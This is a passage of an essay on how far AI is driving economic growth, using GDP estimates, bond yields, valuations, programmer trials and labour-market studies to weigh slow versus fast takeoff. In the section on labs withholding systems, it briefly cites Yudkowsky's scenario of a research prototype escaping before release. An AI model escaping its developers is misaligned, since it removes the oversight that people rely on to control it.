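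Subtracting imports matters even less for Christiano's test, which uses world output, because a server imported into America still adds to the GDP of Taiwan, South Korea or Mexico. The four companies' spending will rise by about $320 billion in 2026, or 0.27% of world output in 2025. Building data centres for them therefore adds at most about 0.3 percentage points to world growth this year. The figure is lower if the builders would otherwise have built something else, or if part of the money goes on higher prices.

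This contribution also depends on spending rising each year. If the companies spent $1 trillion in both 2027 and 2028, the spending would add nothing to growth in 2028, though workers would be building just as many data centres.

### Estimates of AI's share of American growth

Economists' estimates of how much AI adds to American growth differ widely. According to a Gizmodo article, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, while Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" in 2025.

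Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Furman counted all investment in those categories, whether or not it was related to AI, and did not subtract imports. His percentage is also high partly because total growth was low. If equipment and software add about one percentage point, they account for 92% of growth when the economy grows by 1.1%, but only 25% when it grows by 4%.

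Other estimates fall between these two:

- Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, looked at equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. Gizmodo reports their figure of 39% for the third quarter of 2025.
- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, subtracted net imports of computers and parts.
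- TD Securities, whose estimate appears in TMGM's *US GDP*, subtracted semiconductors as well as computers.
- Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and left imports in.
- Menzie Chinn used investment in computers and software, minus imports of computers and semiconductors, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

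| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted | AI's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | Third quarter of 2025 | No | 39% of growth |
| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | About zero |
| TD Securities | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Yes | −0.6 percentage points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Yes | 0.14 percentage points |
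| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 percentage points |
| Knightley | Second quarter of 2026 | No | 44% to 50% of growth |
| Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

The two estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 differ mainly in how they treat imports. Before imports, TD Securities puts the contribution of AI investment at 0.7 points, and Soto and colleagues put it at 0.75. TD Securities then subtracts about 1.3 points for imports, while Soto and colleagues subtract about 0.6. Neither choice is clearly right. Subtracting all imported semiconductors understates AI's contribution, because some go into cars and phones, but subtracting none overstates it. Chinn's estimate leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses mostly American labour, so AI's net contribution in the third quarter was probably somewhat above zero.

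These estimates are sums and don't show what would have happened without AI. Data centre builders compete with other firms for workers, chips and loans. Investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, and some firms can't find construction workers. If AI is displacing other investment, its contribution is smaller than these estimates.

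AI also raises spending through the stock market, because shareholders who feel richer buy more. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn estimates that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, economic growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point. That is about as much as AI investment contributed in late 2025 before subtracting imports. Much of the growth that people attribute to AI may therefore come from what investors expect AI to earn.

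### Growth from using AI

The profitability argument predicts growth that comes from people producing more because they have AI. None of this is that kind of growth, since a country could get the same figures by building warehouses nobody needed.

The effect of AI sales on GDP depends on the buyer. A household's payment for a chatbot counts as consumption, and a foreign firm's counts as exports. When an American firm pays, GDP rises only if the firm produces more. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had. They assumed that the data centres would stay as busy as existing ones and charge similar prices.

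If AI were making the whole economy much more productive, output would be growing much faster than hours worked. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is well above the average since 1947 of 3.1%, as given by James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But growth was 2.2% in the second quarter, 2.1% in the first and about 1.4% at the end of 2025, so it averaged about 2.5% over the four quarters. Unless Americans worked fewer hours in total, output per hour rose by no more than that.

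Productivity growth of 2.5% a year would be good by recent standards but not explosive. Like ordinary growth, it is compatible with every view in the takeoff debate.

Economists disagree about how large the gains from AI will be. The Richmond Fed quotes Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who looked at the tasks that models were meant to perform and found it hard to arrive at very large gains. He was writing in 2024, about much weaker systems than today's. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks AI could bring massive productivity gains.

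### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation for the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and write new procedures. This is a form of investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are making the investment, and too high once it pays off. On a graph, the line dips and then rises, like a J.

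Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, though the ten are producing something valuable. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and the new methods raise output to $12 million. Measured productivity is now a third above its low point but only a fifth above where it started.

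Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the uncounted investment from company share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment, they are probably paying for things like its procedures and trained staff. When the researchers added the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of US productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure.

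The same effect may be hiding some gains from AI now. Soto and colleagues write that when a general-purpose technology gets cheaper, adoption and investment usually follow, and measurable gains come only later. The dynamo followed this pattern.

The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. To hide one percentage point of growth in a year, uncounted investment has to rise by about 1% of output, and to hide five points over five years, it has to rise by about 5%. If true output grew by 19% a year for four years, enough for a slow takeoff, while measured output grew by only 3% a year, uncounted investment would have to make up 44% of true output by the end. Firms couldn't plausibly be spending nearly half their effort on retraining and reorganising. The J-curve can explain why AI's first effects are hard to see, but a slow takeoff would still show up in the national accounts.

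The J-curve also can't explain every missing gain. Measured productivity can be low because firms are making investments that national accounts miss, or because the technology doesn't help them much. Surveys of what firms are doing and experiments on workers can distinguish these explanations better than national accounts can.

### What interest rates should do

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect explosive growth. People who expect to be ten times richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would not expect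 to live to spend their savings.

The usual formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *ρ* measures people's impatience. *γ* is a measure of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. When *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five points.

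Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, concluding from low long-term interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

The signal is weaker when investors are unsure. The table gives the real yield at which investors would be willing to hold a 20-year bond, with the same *ρ* and *γ*. In the ordinary future, consumption grows by 2% a year throughout. In the explosive one, it grows by 2% a year for ten years and then by 30% a year for ten.

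| Probability of the explosive future | Real yield on a 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

If explosive growth comes, everyone will be rich and bond repayments will hardly matter to them. Investors therefore price bonds mainly for a future without it, and a 10% chance of explosive growth raises yields by only half a percentage point. Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors aren't confident explosive growth will come, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

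Half a point is also small compared with the effects of other factors on interest rates. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one point over the past year, according to The National Memo. The article says the usual explanation is AI spending, but its author suspects that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. The yield is a nominal rate, so inflation can also raise it.

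Even if AI is the cause, the rise doesn't necessarily mean that anyone expects an intelligence explosion. AI companies are borrowing heavily, and lenders can charge more when many borrowers compete for the same money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Dylan Patel's firm expects $11 trillion of AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029, about $5 trillion of it borrowed. He thinks this will raise interest rates for everyone else, and that more expensive credit will limit how many data centres get built.

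### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the theory more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a new model made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen.

On average, yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model of how investors price bonds, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or abundance, had become less likely.

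That result counts against the view that markets were already anticipating takeoff. But prices respond only to surprises. If investors had expected a better model than the one a company released, yields could fall even though the model was the best yet. The sample is also small, and other news moves bond yields too. The releases came before most of the growth in AI revenue, so investors may react differently now.

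### What company valuations imply

In theory, the share prices of AI companies are a less clear sign of takeoff than bond prices. Explosive growth raises future profits, which makes shares more valuable, but it also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

If a company pays out all its profits, and they grow at the same rate as the economy forever, its price-to-earnings ratio is 1/(*r* − *g*). If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, this ratio is 100 whatever the growth rate. If *γ* is 2, it is about 33 when growth is 2% and only about 3 when growth is 30%. Dylan Patel makes the same point less formally, saying that people who really believe in AI should expect everything in the economy to trade at two or three times earnings.

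High valuations for AI companies are poor evidence that investors expect an intelligence explosion, because a company can be worth a great deal if it will win customers from its rivals. These valuations are better evidence that investors expect AI companies to take a larger share of an economy growing at about its normal rate.

The sums in dispute are also small compared with those expected in a takeoff. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October 2026. Finance.ua puts the fall at 13%, so the company had been worth about $3.8 trillion. At 33 times profits, that implies profits of about $115 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars.

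### The bubble reading

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 crash, thinks the spending on AI is a mistake. He made his case in Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate from around the start of 2026. He compared $400 billion of Nvidia chips with less than $100 billion of revenue from users of AI products. He expects returns on investment to keep falling as software companies come to own expensive hardware, and he thinks new chips will make today's obsolete within a few years.

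Alphabet assumes that its servers last six years. If that is right, data centres last 20 years, and the four companies divide their $1.4 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2026 between servers and data centres as Alphabet does, these assets lose about $175 billion of value a year. If servers last only three years, the figure is about $325 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic will earn about $90 billion between them in 2026, and they have to pay for staff and research out of that.

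Other customers pay for this equipment too. In the third quarter, revenue at Microsoft's cloud division was $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier, and revenue at Amazon's was $46 billion, up 39%. Their combined revenue rose by about $95 billion at an annual rate, though some of that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Burry also argues that the whole software industry earns less than $1 trillion a year, and that an AI tool replacing a $500 subscription with a $50 one shrinks that market. Google may already have this problem. Its AI answers and chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua.

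The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that Burry was assuming that demand for software is fixed. He thinks AI companies are competing for the money that now pays for labour, tens of trillions of dollars a year. He is right only if AI can do much more of people's work than it does now, and he conceded that everything depends on whether AI keeps improving quickly.

Investors have become more nervous since that debate. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generated $36 billion of free cash flow, the money left after capital spending. A year later they had a shortfall of $45 billion. The four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion of market value after reporting those results.

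### The precursor reading

On the other reading, companies are building because customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Revenue has grown much faster than capital spending, rising from about $1 for every $24 spent in 2025 to $1 for every $8 in 2026. Microsoft cut its plans for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it had too much. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13% in the third quarter, after falling for decades.

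Dylan Patel estimates that computing power usually costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from it. He says SpaceX rented out finished data centres for $25 million to $40 million. These estimates come from a single firm, which sells research about the industry. But if they are roughly right, AI companies would like to buy more computing power at present prices, whereas demand falls when a bubble bursts.

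High demand today doesn't rule out a bubble, because much of that demand comes from AI companies spending investors' money on training. If investors stopped funding them, rents would fall and some data centres would stand empty. If rents fell while AI use kept rising, that would suggest companies had built too much of something useful. It would be much worse for the profitability argument if AI use fell too.

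Investors can lose money on a technology that still transforms the economy. Since early 2020, AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the same stage of the 1990s internet boom, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. Investors lost a great deal of money when that boom ended, but the internet went on to change most industries.

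A crash could still affect takeoff. In Christiano's account, investments keep getting larger, and each must attract the next. If investors left for five years, the run-up would stop and start again later. But the chips would still exist, and they would be cheap. Someone who then found a much better algorithm could immediately run it at enormous scale, as Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect. Large investment in today's AI is evidence for Christiano's view of investors, but it also makes a sudden jump easier if one is possible.

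### What accounts and prices miss

National accounts measure growth slowly. Statisticians publish the first estimate for a quarter about a month after it ends and then revise it. They raised their estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, largely because of new figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). This revision was larger than most estimates of AI's whole contribution to growth. Software prices matter because they determine how much software a given amount of spending represents. If companies spend 10% more on software, they have bought about 8% more if prices rose by 2%, and about 12% more if prices fell by 2%. These prices are likely to be especially hard to measure because AI is changing how people write software.

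The six profitable months that Yudkowsky was willing to imagine for a translator would appear in at most two quarterly figures, and the second might not be published in time.

Free services, such as the unpaid version of ChatGPT, hardly appear at all, apart from what advertisers pay to reach their users.

Research inside an AI company is even harder to see in the national accounts. Statisticians generally value research that a firm does for itself at cost, because nobody buys it. If a laboratory spends $5 billion running AI researchers and they make discoveries worth $100 billion, the accounts will include $5 billion of investment. If the same AI then becomes ten times better at research without costing more, the figure will still be $5 billion.

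Share prices could in principle include that hidden value, but only if investors know about it. Bond prices are a weak guide to the risk that AI kills everyone, because an investor who expects this can borrow money and enjoy it now but can't collect winnings afterwards, so few people have a strong reason to bet on it. Prices therefore roughly reflect what people with money believe about futures in which money still matters.

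## Workplace experiments and adoption surveys

Studies of individual workers and firms show more directly than national accounts how much AI helps, and they test Christiano's fourth premise, that buyers adopt what pays. For a firm to benefit from AI, it has to buy the tool, its staff have to get more done with it, and the extra work has to produce something customers want. Many of the most detailed studies are about programmers, whose output researchers can count. AI companies also earn a lot from programming tools, and most software doesn't need a regulator's approval.

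### Trials that assign AI at random

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time.

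The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Christiano's premise assumes that buyers can tell which tools are profitable to use. If experienced programmers can misjudge a tool this badly, a firm that relies on its staff's opinions may buy one that slows them down, so early sales of AI tools are weaker evidence of their value than they seem. The study's setting was hard for AI, though. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

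METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both results are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, and the range for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

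Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5% and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI halves the total time, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

The refusals don't prove that the benefit is large, since the first trial showed how unreliable developers' beliefs can be. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason to decline. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Together, the two trials make it likely that AI went from slowing these developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but they don't show by how much.

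### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and it merges when it becomes part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

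The company was almost an ideal customer, because it paid for commercial AI coding tools without limiting usage. It still took ten months to reach the target. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a 46% gain. Developers produced about 12% more as soon as they started, and the gain grew as they used the tools more. After nine months, it was 99% by a less cautious calculation. Other statistical methods gave average gains of between 14% and 42%. The true gain is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

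Nine months is short compared with the decades that factories took to adopt electric motors. But Anthropic released three major models during that period, in September, November and February, so some of the growing gain may come from better models rather than practice. The researchers couldn't separate the two. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, the effect was as large as for the real dates.

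AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older projects, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern resembles factory electrification, where owners got the full benefit only in buildings designed for the new motors.

The company's spending on AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Anthropic's existing customers together spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier, and this company's experience shows that such an increase can come with little extra output.

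The purchase could still be worthwhile. If an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, so the tool pays for itself once it raises the value of the engineer's work by about 6%. This supports Christiano's premise that firms buy tools that are profitable to use, but it also means AI revenue can grow enormously from modest productivity gains.

### From code to finished software

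AI sped up writing code at that company much more than checking it. Pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But poorly understood code may take longer than a few months to cause trouble. He and colleagues also did not measure how much the new code was worth.

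*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, looked at what happens after the code is written. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how much the two produced. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

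| Measure | Output after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards the user. Human reviewing and testing are weak links. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

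A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain if people wanted the extra software, but so far they don't seem to. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or users need time to discover them.

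The study leaves out software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which probably accounts for much of the spending on AI coding. It is therefore better evidence about consumer apps than about the value of AI to its biggest customers.

Earlier data show a similar pattern. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, and that this raised developers' output by 3.6%. If all the AI code had been additional, output would have risen by about 41%, so most of it probably replaced code that people would have written.

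### Adoption, pay and jobs

Outside programming, researchers mostly have to rely on surveys and payroll records, and Denmark's are unusually good. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

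Employers adopted chatbots quickly. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 43% of employers encouraged their use, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it, according to RFBerlin's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Chatbots were used by 41% of workers whose employers had no policy, compared with 93% of workers whose employers did the most to promote them.

Yet workers who used chatbots earned no more than similar workers who didn't, and worked the same hours. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average time saved at 3%, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, and found that little of the gain reached workers' pay.

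A firm can sensibly pay for a gain that small. If a worker earns $5,000 a month, 3% of their time is worth $150, several times the price of a $20 subscription. This is an example of rapid, profitable adoption with almost no visible effect on the economy. Pay and hours are also poor measures of output, since a firm can keep the gain as profit or its staff can take longer breaks.

Slow adoption doesn't explain the Danish result well. According to the University of Chicago's page on *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the effects were just as close to zero among early adopters, intensive users and workplaces that had invested substantially. If the tools had been very useful and firms had just been slow to adopt them, the workplaces that invested substantially should have seen larger effects, though even they may have needed more than two years to reorganise.

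The records end before coding agents became common, and later American data look somewhat different. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. This gap has steadily widened. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

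Firms may therefore already be using AI in place of some junior staff, which would be evidence that they adopt technology when it is profitable. But AI probably isn't the only cause of the fall in junior employment. Tucker found in *You're (not) Hired* that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, and that the drop in hiring began immediately. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so something else must explain at least the start of the decline.

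Other studies found gains. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with little effect on unemployment. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked 21,559 American firms' spending on AI to their staff numbers. The heaviest spenders grew their workforce by about 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%, while light spenders saw no clear change. The data come from Ramp, a payments company that employs two of the researchers. Growing firms also have more money to spend on AI, so their growth may explain the spending. Jobs for young people could still have fallen overall, because growing firms can take business from others.

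None of these effects is close to the size that a slow takeoff would require. Even the 19% gap concerns a small part of the workforce.

### Slow diffusion or weak systems

There are two main explanations for why widely available AI has had such small effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any technology spreads slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. On this view, AI could already do much more than firms have it do.

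Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls that explanation "cope". He thinks AI earns little outside programming because it can't do most jobs. His main argument, which he takes from Byrnes, is that skilled immigrants start doing useful work in a new economy almost immediately, so an AI with the same abilities would too. It would even have advantages over a human recruit, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could start another without risking a bad hire.

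Patel argues that people are valuable because they learn on the job. In his example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a system to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her next task would need another system. Nobody will pay for a custom training run for every small part of a job.

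In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Ege Erdil says that AI that can book flights and hotels doesn't replace a travel agent, because booking takes up only a small part of the agent's time. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu think AI will need several more major abilities before it can replace most remote workers. Besiroglu says that $100 billion of revenue at OpenAI wouldn't change his mind much, but that around $500 billion would.

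Patel uses revenue in the same way. He wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times AI companies' revenue. That ratio seems too high even for December 2025, when the leading companies had a run rate of $30.5 billion. If the wages are $30 trillion, the ratio was about 1,000. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $131 billion, and the ratio was about 230. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and they are on course to do so sooner.

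The rapid growth supports him on one point, because the models became much more capable within a year, while most firms didn't become four times better at adopting technology. The studies of programmers also point towards capability. The first METR trial found that the tools of early 2025 slowed experts down even when they used them freely. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the increases coincided with major model releases.

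Patel's comparison with immigrants is limited, however, because immigrants usually fill jobs that already exist, and a country takes in only a small number each year relative to its workforce. Their success doesn't show how quickly firms could find work for a hundred million new employees. A firm also knows how to supervise a person and whom to blame for a mistake.

Other findings fit slow diffusion better. He and colleagues studied a company that gave everyone unlimited access to the same tools, and it still needed most of a year to get the benefit. In Denmark, employer policy strongly affected who used chatbots. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for, and found that researchers' ratings of what AI could help with explain only part of the variation in who uses it. If AI's ability alone determined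 use, those ratings should predict it well, though errors in the ratings may explain some of the mismatch.

The bottleneck in code review fits both explanations. A company could release more software by reorganising so that AI reviews its code. But people have to check AI's code because it makes mistakes, and a more reliable system would need less checking.

Evidence up to early 2025 suggests that the AI systems were weak, since even the keenest users gained little. Evidence from late 2025 onwards suggests that weak systems are only part of the explanation, because AI now produces code faster than firms can use it. It would be rash to extend this conclusion to most other occupations, where nobody has measured output as carefully.

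Slow diffusion counts against Christiano's fourth premise. If Patel is right that buyers adopt quickly, the weak point is the second premise. Systems that can pass very hard exams earn far less than the workers they resemble, so a slightly worse version of a human-level worker may be much less useful than a real one.

Patel still expects a gradual run-up. He thinks AI companies will have a series of partial successes in building systems that learn on the job, and that human-level learning may take another five to ten years. He expects competitors to copy each advance quickly, so he doesn't think the first company will gain a large lead. On that forecast, revenue would climb from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars over several years, much as Christiano predicts.

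### Regulation as a barrier

Yudkowsky blames the lag mainly on regulators and bureaucracies, as in his vaccine example. He told Christiano in 2021 that the economy rejects small amounts of cleverness and rewards only amounts large enough to get past the bureaucracy. He thinks aeroplanes and medical devices are so expensive mainly because of regulation, so a better design would change little. He also thinks flawless translation wouldn't open up world trade or migration, because language isn't the only barrier.

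Christiano replied that some places might refuse to build new things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries tend to make the same mistakes together, and gave their immigration restrictions as an example.

Regulation would make a slow takeoff harder but not impossible. If rules froze half of the world economy, the other half would have to triple in four years for total output to double, which requires growth of about 32% a year. If rules froze four-fifths of it, the rest would have to grow sixfold, or about 57% a year. Both figures assume that people would readily replace what the frozen industries sell with more from the others. If the two were complements, the required growth would be higher.

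Regulation can't explain the small effects in the studies above. Software companies don't usually need a government's permission to release a new version, yet releases rose much less than code. Only 6% of the Danish employers banned chatbots. But researchers study these workplaces because AI is common there, so the studies provide little evidence about hospitals, building sites or airlines, where Yudkowsky's argument is strongest. He forecast that any jump in AI income would come from a lightly regulated field such as programming, and that has held up well so far.

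### Whether the lag shrinks

Christiano expects deployment lag to shrink as AI becomes more capable. This should be true of lag that comes from human effort, since a more capable AI can do more of the work of integrating itself into a firm. Regulatory delays would not shrink in this way, because a mandatory two-year trial takes two years however good the product is.

Some of the evidence supports him. Judging by Anthropic's sales, customers now move to new models within months. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that AI wrote rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026, and rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The company also reorganised its reviewing within months of the mandate, though partly by having people check less.

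These are eager customers in the industry that AI suits best, and switching models is much easier than adopting AI for the first time. A better test would compare how long similar firms take to get the same gain. If firms that start using AI agents in 2027 get as much from them in three months as this company did in nine, the lag is shrinking, as Christiano expects. If they also need nine months, while AI companies keep releasing better models every few months, a growing part of what AI can do will go unused.

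## Companies that hold back their strongest systems

AI can also go unused because its owner decides not to sell it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, for example, a research prototype escapes before the company has any customers for it.

### When withholding makes sense

A firm can use a model and sell access to it at the same time, because many copies can run at once. But each chip can do only one job at a time, so the firm must divide its chips between the two. Chips have been scarce in 2026. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, renting an Nvidia chip from 2022 cost 50% more by July than it had in December, although the price of computing power usually falls by about 30% a year.

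Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 megawatts of chips. The highest-paying customer would pay $100 million a year for the AI that one megawatt can run, and each further customer would pay slightly less, down to $20 million for the last. The first megawatt used for research is worth $200 million to the laboratory, and the last $50 million. The laboratory does best when one more megawatt would be worth the same in either use, so it sells about 220 megawatts and keeps 780 for research.

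If better AI then doubles the value of research, the last megawatt used for research is worth $100 million. That is the most any customer would pay, so the laboratory stops selling AI. A firm could therefore sell a lot of AI for years and stop just as its systems became good at AI research.

Selling a model can also help competitors, who can train their own models on its answers. Suppose selling a model for six months would bring in $12 billion but let rivals catch up two months sooner. The owner should hold it back only if each month of its lead is worth more than $6 billion. If a firm is worried about misuse or breaking the law, it can often block the dangerous functions and sell the rest.

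### How laboratories divide their chips

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2025, up to 44% went to serving paying customers. Spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold over the year, while spending on research and internal use rose about fivefold.

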